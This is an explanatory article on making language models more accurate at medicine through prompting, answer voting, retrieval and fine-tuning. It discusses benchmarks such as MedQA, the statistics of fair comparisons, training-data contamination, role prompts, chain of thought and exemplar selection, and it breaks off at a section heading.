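# Prompting, ensembling and retrieval as alternatives to fine-tuning for medical accuracy

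## Four ways to make a language model more accurate about medicine

A large language model is a program that continues text. Doctors, students and patients ask medical questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong. There are four main ways to make them more accurate: write a better prompt (the text the model receives), ask several times and combine the answers, supply passages from medical documents along with the question, or train the model further on medical data. Only the last, called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. The other three are called inference-time methods because they work while the model is answering.

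### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It computes these probabilities using its weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. During training, the model is run over vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and its weights are adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions.

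No step in this procedure checks a statement against current medical knowledge. The model is trained to predict the next token in a document, whether that document is a current guideline, a thirty-year-old textbook or a forum post. It does learn some facts this way, because encoding some pharmacology in its weights helps it predict the next word of a pharmacology chapter. But the model produces equally fluent text where its weights encode little, and the result can be a hallucination, a fabricated or unsupported statement presented as fact. Most systems also pick at random among the likelier tokens, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is, so the same model can give two different answers to one question.

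### One question, four routes

An exam question from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates each method. A 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip abroad. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but a urine culture is negative. The four options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The right answer is chlamydia, which does not grow in a routine urine culture. In the simplest set-up, the model receives only the case and the four options.

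A better prompt adds text around the same case. It may include an instruction to reason step by step before picking an option. The model then writes a chain of thought (white cells but no growth, a recent exposure, so probably an organism that ordinary culture misses), and the probabilities for the final choice depend on those lines as well as on the case. The prompt may also open with exemplars, say five other exam questions with their reasoning and answers. Exemplars add some medical information, whereas the instruction to reason adds none, but they require a stock of solved questions. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, took theirs from the training portions of the benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the reasoning. Prompts take hours to write and test, and they give the model more text to process for every question.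 Nori and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on a set of mathematics problems changed by more than 10% when only the prompt changed.

Combining several answers means sending the case to the model more than once. With some randomness switched on, each run may follow a different line of reasoning, and a short program then takes the most common answer. Models can favour an option because of its place in the list, so the options can be reordered between runs, with chlamydia first in one copy and third in the next. The method adds no information and needs no data, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. Nori and colleagues used five runs per question in their standard recipe, while Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, used as many as 44.

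Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. Jin and colleagues assembled 18 medical textbooks, cut into 231,581 paragraphs, to go with their English questions. For the urinary case, the useful paragraph is in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. According to it, at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs of inflammation there, but they generally have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. With that paragraph in the prompt, the model depends less on what its weights encode. The search may have difficulty finding the paragraph because the textbook uses the word "pyuria" where the question describes white blood cells under a microscope. The collection must also contain the answer. Two doctors checked 100 of the English questions for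 Jin and colleagues and found enough evidence in the textbooks for 88. RAG requires money and labour to choose documents, build an index, keep both current, and process the longer prompts.

A fine-tuned model receives the same text as in the plainest set-up, the case alone, but training on medical examples has changed its weights, so that text now leads to different probabilities. Depending on the examples, the model can learn the form and conventions of a task, and sometimes facts. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, reviewed 35 studies of adapted clinical models and found training sets ranging from 20 electrocardiogram images to the records of 274,348 people. Most of the cost is for expert labelling and computation before the model is used, and each answer then costs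 about the same as it did before fine-tuning. The developer needs either the weights or a provider that offers tuning as a service. When a better base model appears, the developer has to repeat the training, whereas a document collection can be reused unchanged.

Nobody has to pick just one. Eleven of the 35 studies combined several methods in a single system.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

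Suppose the model wrongly picks lupus. It may lack a fact it needed because the training text never contained that fact, or contained it too rarely for the model to learn it, as can happen with a hospital's private antibiotic protocol or a rare disease. Alternatively, the model may have learned the fact but not used it. If asked directly, it might correctly state that chlamydia causes white cells in the urine with a negative culture, yet still get the full case wrong, because the case also mentions that the man's mother has rheumatoid arthritis, which many texts discuss alongside lupus. Or the fact may be out of date because guidelines have changed since the developers collected the training text.

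The methods differ in which of these they can repair.

| Why the answer is wrong | Better prompt | Several answers combined | Retrieved passages | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Only if the prompt itself states the fact | No | Yes, if the collection holds it and the search finds it | Sometimes, if the training examples contain it |
| The fact is there but unused | Often | Yes, where the right answer is already the most common one | Sometimes, as a reminder | Often, on a narrow task |
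| The fact is out of date | Only if the prompt states the new fact | No | Yes, as long as someone updates the collection | Until the next change, then again after retraining |

Patel and colleagues judge that many errors of general models come from outdated, incomplete or nonspecific medical knowledge rather than poor command of language. This would limit what prompting alone can do, and their review found that changing the prompt could not make up for clinical knowledge the model lacked. But prompting did help in one study they reviewed, which tested seven models on guideline questions about preventing heart infection in dental patients. A short opening text that cast the model as an expert raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0%. The text contained no cardiology, so the models presumably already had the knowledge behind the extra right answers. These figures deserve some caution because Patel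 and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias.

A less obvious weakness of voting is that it can make outdated advice look reliable. If a model has learned last decade's recommendation, five runs will probably all return it, but their agreement only shows that the model is consistent. Fine-tuning on new recommendations has a related problem, because a modest number of new examples has to outweigh everything the original training text contained about the old practice.

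All three failures look like the same wrong multiple-choice answer, but some simple tests help distinguish them. If the model gets the underlying fact right when asked for it on its own, the fact was in its weights but the model didn't use it in the case. If repeated runs sometimes produce the right answer, that is weaker evidence of the same problem, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the model answers correctly only once the relevant passage is in the prompt, the fact was probably missing or outdated, although a passage can also help the model use a fact already in its weights. If the model still answers incorrectly with the right passage in the prompt, more documents are unlikely to help.

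### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of public test sets. The most common is MedQA, from Jin, Pan and colleagues, who also supplied the urinary case. Its English part has 12,723 four-option questions from US licensing exams and mock tests, of which 1,273 form the test set. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7%, where guessing gives 25%. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports 96.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview with a simple prompt and no examples, which leaves little room for any method to show a gain. Some of the remaining errors are due to flawed questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, lists MedQA questions that can't be answered properly because they refer to a photograph or heart tracing missing from the dataset.

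*MedMCQA* (2022) draws on Indian medical entrance exams: about 194,000 four-option questions over 21 subjects. Published scores usually refer to a subset of 4,183.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading more than recall. Its questions come from the titles of research papers, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model is given the paper's abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. On the 500-question test set, a single human annotator scored 78.0%, and answering "yes" every time scores about 55%. The standard version barely tests retrieval because it supplies the evidence, so *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a variant that withholds the abstract and requires the system to find evidence itself.

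*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a general exam of 57 subjects. Medical studies commonly use six of them (clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine), which have 1,089 questions in all. The professional medicine questions come from US licensing material, on which human test-takers at the 95th percentile score around 87%.

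OpenAI's HealthBench replaces multiple-choice questions with 5,000 conversations, mostly synthetic, between a model and a patient or health professional. The model writes a free-text reply, and another model grades it against criteria written by 262 physicians. Some criteria reward asking for missing information or sending the person to emergency care, skills that an exam with complete case descriptions cannot test. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from clinicians' own chats with a model. Physicians' replies score 0.437 out of 1 on it, according to figures in *MDIA* (2026), so unlike MedQA, it is far from saturated.

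### Why medicine once seemed to need its own models

Before about 2022, the case for specialist training was strong because language models were small, and a small model trained on general text had little capacity to spare for medicine. Researchers therefore built models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT by using biomedical text for pretraining, the long first stage of training on raw text without labelled answers. Most of this text was abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. According to Nori and colleagues, biomedical pretraining gave first-generation models an unambiguous advantage. The results were still modest by later standards. The best system in the original PubMedQA paper, a fine-tuned version of a similar biomedical model called BioBERT, scored 68.1% on that benchmark, ten points below the human annotator.

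Google then applied medical tuning to much larger models. Its general model Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. Med-PaLM adapted Flan-PaLM with a tuning set that five clinicians prepared. Med-PaLM 2, built on the newer PaLM 2 with fuller fine-tuning, reached 86.5%. Med-PaLM 2 had a stronger base model and more tuning than its predecessors, and it also used an elaborate prompting and voting scheme. These combined changes made the scores hard to interpret, although they seemed to confirm that the best medical model would be a medically trained one.

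Meanwhile, general models were improving with no medical training beyond what was on the web. GPT-3.5 performed at or near the passing mark of the US licensing exam. GPT-4 exceeded that mark by more than 20 points with five fixed examples in its prompt, and later in 2023 it overtook Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA using only prompting and voting, in a method called Medprompt. When Warner and colleagues compared 61 models in 2026, medically tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 models beat the untuned originals, but general-purpose models from large commercial developers took the top five places on the tasks with checkable answers. Medical training can therefore improve a model and still leave it behind a stronger general one, so whether fine-tuning "wins" or "loses" depends on whether the tuned model is compared with its untuned original or with a stronger general model.

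## Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison between two ways of improving a model changes only the method. This takes five steps: fixing the base model and its version, writing a competent plain prompt as the baseline, spending the same effort on tuning each method, keeping back some questions that nobody looks at until the end, and comparing the methods on the same questions. Skipping a step can create an apparent gain as large as those that studies report.

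### Model, baseline and tuning

A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and companies that run models on their own servers sometimes change them without notice. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions and recorded the exact model identifier, the settings and the time of every request. Many medical studies record less. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications and found that 67.8% of those naming a model gave enough detail to identify the version, while the figure for randomised trials was 50.0%. It also found that by mid-2026 the newest model named in a publication was on average about 18 months old when the publication appeared. Published gains were therefore often measured on a model that the reader would no longer choose,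 and they need checking on the current one.

The baseline prompt should state the task, give the question and its options, and specify the form of the answer, because a careless baseline makes any method look good. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) counted an answer as wrong if the model merely repeated the list of options or picked more than one. This rule is reasonable, but under it a method that only fixes the format of answers will seem to improve medical accuracy.

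Jeong and colleagues also measured how much unequal tuning matters. They compared seven medical models, each made by training an open general model further on medical text, with their original versions. For each model separately, they tried 11 prompt formats and chose the best on validation questions before running the test. The medical models were significantly better in 9.4% of these zero-shot comparisons (with no worked examples in the prompt). They then repeated the analysis, but gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models now won 70.5% of the time. Some of the increase comes from dropping the significance test, since without it there are almost no ties and two equally good models would each win about half the time. But 70.5% is well above half, which suggests that the choice of prompt also contributed.

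Methods need to be tuned on different questions from the ones used to test them. If someone tries twenty prompts on the test questions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. The chosen prompt is overfitted, meaning that it suits those questions better than it will suit new ones. The usual remedy is to divide the questions into three sets. The training set supplies exemplars or fine-tuning data, the validation set is used to choose between versions of a method, and the test set is used only after every choice is final.

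### Points and errors

In the best-known result in this field, GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2. The gain is 3.7 percentage points, which Nori and colleagues also describe as a 27% reduction in errors. Both figures are correct, since Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 9.8% wrong, and 3.7 is 27% of 13.5. Out of 1,273 questions, GPT-4 got about 125 wrong and Med-PaLM 2 about 172, a difference of 47.

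The same 3.7 points would be a 7% reduction in errors for a model starting at 50%. Error reduction is arguably more useful to a doctor who has to catch the mistakes, but it makes small gains look larger as scores approach 100%. The top models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored 94.7% on MedQA, which leaves 68 wrong answers. A method that fixed 17 of them would cut errors by 25% but raise the score by only 1.3 points. Reporting both the point gain and the error reduction, along with the number of questions, is safest.

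### How much could be luck

A different set of 1,273 questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, which allows the use of standard survey arithmetic. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For Medprompt's score:

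√(0.902 × 0.098 / 1,273) = 0.0083, and 1.96 × 0.0083 = 0.016

The margin of error is 1.6 points either way, so the score is compatible with a true accuracy from 88.6% to 91.8%. Nori and colleagues also report 90.6% for a larger version of Medprompt, which uses 20 exemplars and 11 runs instead of 5 of each. That is five more correct answers, too few to show from the totals alone whether the larger version is better.

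The difference between 86.5% and 90.2% passes this check. The margin on a difference between two separate scores is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is 2.5 points, less than the 3.7-point difference. Many other comparisons fail. On PubMedQA, Medprompt's 82.0% beat Med-PaLM 2's 81.8% by one question out of 500. The medical genetics part of MMLU has only 100 questions, so a score of 92% has a margin of more than 5 points.

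The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If a benchmark asks five questions about each patient, a model that misreads the case may get all five wrong, so the real margin is wider. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

Random sampling of answers adds more noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, which is especially useful on small tests. In a 198-question example from Miller, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce the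 noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

### Comparing question by question

Comparing total scores wastes information when both methods answered the same questions. Most questions are easy for both methods or hard for both, so they don't help show which method is better. A paired test compares the methods on the remaining questions, which only one of them answered correctly.

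Suppose a plain prompt gets 1,100 of the 1,273 MedQA questions right (86.4%), and two new methods, A and B, each get 1,124 right (88.3%). Each method gains 1.9 points, but the margin of error on the difference between the totals is 2.6 points, so the totals alone don't show whether either method helps. The invented counts below show how the individual answers might look.

| | Method A against the plain prompt | Method B against the plain prompt |
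|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,080 | 1,000 |
| Only the plain prompt right | 20 | 100 |
| Only the new method right | 44 | 124 |
| Both wrong | 129 | 49 |

McNemar's test uses only the two middle rows. If a new method were no better than the plain prompt, each question on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

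Method A fixed 44 answers and spoiled 20, which gives (44 − 20)² / (44 + 20) = 9.0. Chance would produce a value at least this large about three times in a thousand. Method B fixed 124 and spoiled 100, which gives (124 − 100)² / (124 + 100) = 2.6, and chance would produce a value at least that large about one time in nine. Both methods have a net gain of 24, but B's could easily be luck because it changed far more answers in both directions. A hospital might also care about the 100 questions that B newly gets wrong, which the totals don't show.

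Nananukul and Kejriwal used this test to compare a majority vote of twelve models with the best single model. The vote answered 88.0% of 3,076 questions correctly, and the single model answered 88.3%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good, was 0.47, so there was no evidence that either was better.

A paired comparison still needs enough questions. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 1-point difference would take about 8,700. MedQA has enough questions to detect a 3-point difference that reliably, but not a 1-point difference.

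Comparing more than two methods increases the chance of a false positive. Six methods make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 tests at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false positives on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

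### GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2

Sampling error does not explain the gap between Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2, but the comparison breaks the first rule of the procedure because the two systems use different base models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, as well as different methods. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives enough figures for Med-PaLM 2 to show how much this matters. The scores below are for MedQA.

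| Model | Medical fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt | Elaborate prompting and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | No | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Med-PaLM 2, tuned on several datasets | Yes | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2, tuned only on MedQA | Yes | Not in the main results | 86.5% (best result) |
| GPT-4, public version | No | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4-base, unreleased version | No | 86.1% | Not in the main results |

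The first row, which is needed to measure the effect of fine-tuning, is empty. Without a score for PaLM 2 before its medical training, we can't tell how much of the 3.7-point gap comes from the base model, the fine-tuning or the prompting. The last row shows how large the base model's effect could be. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4-base scored 4.7 points more than the public GPT-4, so two versions of one general model differed by more than the headline gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

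The published "best" scores for Med-PaLM 2 also come from whichever strategy worked best on each dataset, whereas Nori and colleagues used one strategy, Medprompt, throughout. On PubMedQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% with its standard voting scheme and 81.8% after further work on the prompt. Singhal and colleagues did that work on separate development questions, which is legitimate tuning. Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% on MedQA came from a separate version of the model, fine-tuned on that benchmark alone. Medprompt's lead there over the version meant for general medical use is 4.8 points. These choices favoured Med-PaLM 2, so they can't explain its lower scores.

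The comparison can still help a buyer choose between two finished systems, because it shows which one scored higher. It is of little use for deciding whether to prompt or fine-tune an existing model. The rise from 81.4% to 90.2% is better evidence for that decision because both figures are for GPT-4, although it measures only the combined effect of the examples, reasoning and voting.

### Questions that were in the training data

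Nori and colleagues took more care than most with held-back questions. Before designing Medprompt, they randomly set aside 20% of each of their nine datasets and did not look at those questions until the final test. Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the held-back ones, where an overfitted prompt would have done worse. The held-back part of MedQA has only about 255 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so a small amount of overfitting could have gone undetected, but a large amount is unlikely.

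It cannot rule out contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The 20% was hidden from the people writing the prompt, but it had been on the public web for years. If GPT-4 had memorised all of MedQA, it would have scored equally well on both parts. Nori and colleagues say this concern remains. An earlier probe of GPT-4 found no sign of memorisation, and the model did similarly well on exam questions behind a paywall, but neither result proves that the public questions were absent from its training data.

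Developers can search a model's training data directly for test questions. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if it appeared in full in a document in PaLM 2's training text, or shared at least 512 consecutive characters with one. By this measure, 0.9% of MedQA questions overlapped, compared with 48% of MMLU's medical genetics questions. Accuracy was significantly higher on overlapping questions in only one of nine datasets, MedMCQA, where the difference was 4.6 points. The search did not check whether the document also contained the answer, and shortening the required match to 120 characters raised the MedQA figure to 11%.

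Outsiders usually have no access to the training data, so they probe the model instead. For *MedFact* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese medical texts, researchers gave models the first half of each text and asked for the rest. The continuations shared almost no wording with the originals. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. Accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct, but most correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct. This probe can be wrong, because a model may guess a question from distinctive options or fail to reproduce one it was trained on. Probes may also miss exposure to the answers, which matters most. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports limited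 contamination, but its probe tested only exposure to the questions.

A stronger safeguard is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. Nori and colleagues added a 2024 Japanese licensing exam to their later study of o1-preview. *PersianMedQA* (2025) covers Iranian residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy held steady on the 2023–2024 questions, which most of the models could not have seen in training, but dipped on those from 2020–2021, probably because those exams were harder. A change in difficulty can look like contamination in any year-by-year comparison.

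An exam released after one model's training cutoff may be in a later model's training data, so some benchmarks regularly add new questions. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collect cases every week from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. Of the 38 models they tested, 32 scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full set, and the largest drop was 3.99%. Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

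New questions are most useful when every method answers them with the same base model. If this year's exam is harder, it is harder for every method, including the plain prompt, so the paired comparison still holds. A gain that appears on old public questions but disappears on new ones should be treated as weak evidence.

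## Writing the prompt: step-by-step reasoning and worked examples

Testing a new prompt in such a comparison takes fewer resources than testing any other method. Besides the question, a medical prompt can have five parts: an instruction stating the task, a role for the model to adopt, a required form for the answer, a request for reasoning, and worked examples. Almost every prompt has an instruction and a required form. The other three are optional, and each has raised accuracy on some medical tasks and lowered it or left it unchanged on others.

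### Instruction, role and output format

A prompt for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) shows the first three parts. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instructed models to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care, or seek emergency care. They told the models to use only the information in the case and to reply with a single letter. The prompt began with one sentence giving the model a role, such as an emergency department physician.

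A single-letter answer is easy for a program to score, but it leaves no room for written reasoning. A prompt that asks for reasoning should ask for the answer last, because an explanation written after the letter can't change the choice.

Giving the model a doctor's role makes little difference on exam questions. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (Liang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared seven doctor roles with a neutral request and an irrelevant opening ("This is a sentence.") in six models. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy with the roles differed from these controls by less than 2 points, and most differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA as a medical student and 78.2% as an expert doctor. In three open models, Liang and colleagues also switched off the internal units that responded most to each role. Accuracy fell by about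 the same amount whichever role's units they switched off, so they found no sign that a model reasons differently as a resident than as a student.

Roles can matter more when the task involves judging risk. Abdullahi and colleagues tested five medical models on 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and on 201 routine cases. Telling the models to act as emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. The roles also made the models choose the emergency category more often, which probably explains both results. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models drew on extra medical knowledge, and a hospital that tested the prompt only on emergency patients would miss the drop in accuracy on routine cases.

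Adjectives control risk no better. Abdullahi and colleagues also described the physician as "cautious" or "bold". HuatuoGPT-o1-72B chose emergency care for 72% of patients with "cautious" and 69% with "bold", but Google's MedGemma-27B chose it more often with "bold" (87%) than with "cautious" (85%).

Role prompts do change how answers read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts over 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles and found small overall differences in quality. The roles made answers sound more expert and more structured, but less readable and less direct. Medicine was among the fields where they worked best. This may be why people keep using them, which is reasonable when the output is advice for a patient. The 6.4-point accuracy gain on dental questions in one of the studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed looks like an exception.

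### Asking for reasoning

The following question is adapted from one that Liévin, Hother and colleagues used in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022).

> A 9-year-old boy has acute T-cell leukaemia with the chromosome change t(9;22). Three days after chemotherapy, he has a fever and very few neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. Which factor points most strongly to a poor prognosis: (A) his age, (B) the genetics of the leukaemia, (C) the fever and low neutrophils, or (D) how the illness first appeared?

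The right answer is B. The two prompts differ only in what follows the question.

| | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text after the question | "Among A through D, the answer is" | "Let's think step by step" |
| What the model writes | One letter | Several sentences of reasoning |
| Text added after that | None | "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" |
| What the model writes | Nothing more | One letter |

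Writing out the steps can change the answer. With the direct prompt, the model has to link t(9;22) to a poor prognosis within the computation that produces a single letter. With the step-by-step prompt, it can first write that this chromosome change carries a poor prognosis, then use that sentence when predicting the letter. The model also does more computation, since it runs once for every token of the reasoning.

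In symbols, let *y* be the prompt, *z* the chain of thought and *x* the answer. A direct prompt produces *x* with probability p(*x* | *y*). With chain of thought, the model first draws *z* from p(*z* | *y*) and then draws *x* from p(*x* | *y*, *z*). The overall probability of an answer is the sum over all possible chains:

p(*x* | *y*) = Σ p(*z* | *y*) · p(*x* | *y*, *z*)

A single run uses only one chain from this sum. If that chain contains a false statement, the answer depends on that statement.

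This happened when Liévin and colleagues gave the leukaemia question to InstructGPT, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, with several versions of the request. When asked for inductive reasoning, the model went through the four factors, identified the chromosome change as significant and chose B. When asked to think "like a medical expert", its reasoning included the claim that children under 10 relapse much more often, and it chose A. When asked to derive the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), it began by explaining the fever, which was not what the question asked, and also chose A.

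Chain of thought had produced large gains on arithmetic and commonsense problems, but the early results across whole medical benchmarks were disappointing. On MedQA, InstructGPT scored 46.0% with the direct prompt and averaged 46.1% with five chain-of-thought prompts. With chain of thought, its score fell from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. Liévin and colleagues also tried 29 medical variations on "Let's think step by step", but the four they selected for the full test did not significantly beat the original.

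A medical expert on the team then read 50 of the chains, 34 of which had led to a wrong answer. Of these 34, 29 contained a reasoning error and 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, but 22 also contained some correct, relevant knowledge. Almost half of the 34 were inconclusive, meaning that the reasoning did not narrow the options to one and the final request forced a choice. InstructGPT evidently had more medical knowledge than its score indicated, but it could not reliably use that knowledge to reach an answer.

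Stronger models benefited more from step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4 in 2023, adding chain of thought contributed more than any other component to Medprompt's gain on MedQA. Later reasoning models write out such steps by default, so prompting for them helps less.

### Choosing the exemplars

Worked examples show the model how long an answer should be, what form it should take and what kind of reasoning is expected. They can matter a great deal for a model with little training in following instructions. Codex, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI trained on program code, reasoned poorly when Liévin and colleagues only asked it to think step by step. With five worked examples and a vote over 100 answers per question, it scored 60.2% on MedQA, just above the passing mark of 60%.

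The simplest approach is to use the same few exemplars for every question. But five fixed examples can't resemble every case, and an exemplar on heart failure may be little help with a skin rash. Nori and colleagues instead selected exemplars separately for each question, from a training set with known answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every training question through an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Store the vectors.
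2. Turn the new question into a vector with the same embedding model.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the new vector and each stored one, and rank the training questions by it.
4. Insert the top *k* questions, with their reasoning and answers, in front of the new question.

The cosine similarity of two vectors **q** and **v** is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

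cos(**q**, **v**) = (**q** · **v**) / (|**q**| |**v**|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the new question is the earlier case of the man with painful urination, with the vector **q** = (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The training set has three questions, with invented vectors.

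| Training question | Vector | Dot product with **q** | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea in a young man | (6, 2, 3) | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.95 |
| Bladder infection in an older woman | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.89 |
| Broken wrist | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.44 |

With *k* = 2, the prompt includes the gonorrhoea and bladder questions and leaves out the wrist question. The gonorrhoea vector ranks first even though it is the furthest from **q** in straight-line distance, because cosine similarity compares only direction, not length. Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model to choose Medprompt's five exemplars.

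This method works best with a large pool of solved questions. MedQA has about 10,200 training questions, so most new cases will closely resemble some of them. In a small pool, even the most similar exemplars may differ greatly from the new case. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, found that similar exemplars did not consistently beat random ones. They suggest that close matches may make the prompt less varied. But their pool held only about 30% of at most 36 cases, and for one task they chose three exemplars from about six. The similar and random selections would often share an exemplar or two, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger pools.

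A large pool of worked examples may contain a near-copy of a test question. The search will then find the copy and put its answer in the prompt, so anyone measuring the gain should remove near-copies first.

### Who writes the reasoning

Most question banks give only the correct letter, but a chain-of-thought exemplar also needs the reasoning. Clinicians wrote this reasoning for Google's Med-PaLM models. Nori and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 each training question with its options and asked for an explanation followed by a final answer. They kept the question, explanation and answer as a possible exemplar only if the answer matched the key, assuming that the reasoning behind a wrong answer could not be trusted.

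This filter checks only the final letter, so wrong reasoning passes if it ends in the right answer. One of InstructGPT's chains for the leukaemia question would have passed because it chose B, the correct answer, even though it said that children with leukaemia generally do better than adults and then concluded that all the factors, including the boy's age, pointed to a poor prognosis. The expert who read 50 chains for Liévin and colleagues found wrong or insufficient knowledge in 4 of the 16 that reached the right answer, and a wrong reasoning step in 2. Those are small numbers from an older model, but a hospital that builds its own exemplars should have a clinician read a sample of them.

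Chai and Zomorrodi weakened the filter further. When a model didn't produce enough correct chains, they gave it the right answer and asked it to write an explanation. An exemplar made this way always ends in the right letter, so checking the answer can't filter out bad explanations.

Even with imperfect filtering, GPT-4's own reasoning worked better than the experts'. Nori and colleagues compared the two on MedQA, with five fixed exemplars and no voting. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with self-written reasoning and 83.8% with the expert-written reasoning from Med-PaLM 2. The 3.1-point difference is slightly more than the margin of error of about 2.7 points.

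Nori and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4's own reasoning may better suit its strengths and limitations. Alternatively, the experts' reasoning may rest on assumptions that don't hold for every MedQA question, while GPT-4's is more neutral. They also note that GPT-4's explanations were longer and used smaller steps. In one example, a marathon runner has pain on the right side of his ribs, and the task is to choose the muscle that would help correct the problem. The expert's explanation is essentially one fact, that among the options only the pectoralis minor arises from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 first named the muscle mainly responsible for breathing out, noted that it wasn't an option, and then explained how the pectoralis minor can pull the ribs down.

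The experiment can't separate these explanations, because author and length changed together. A fair test would have experts write explanations as long and detailed as GPT-4's. The experts also wrote their exemplars for a different model. The result does show that developers don't need to pay clinicians to write the reasoning, at least for exam questions with a reliable answer key.

### Tasks where these prompts lower accuracy

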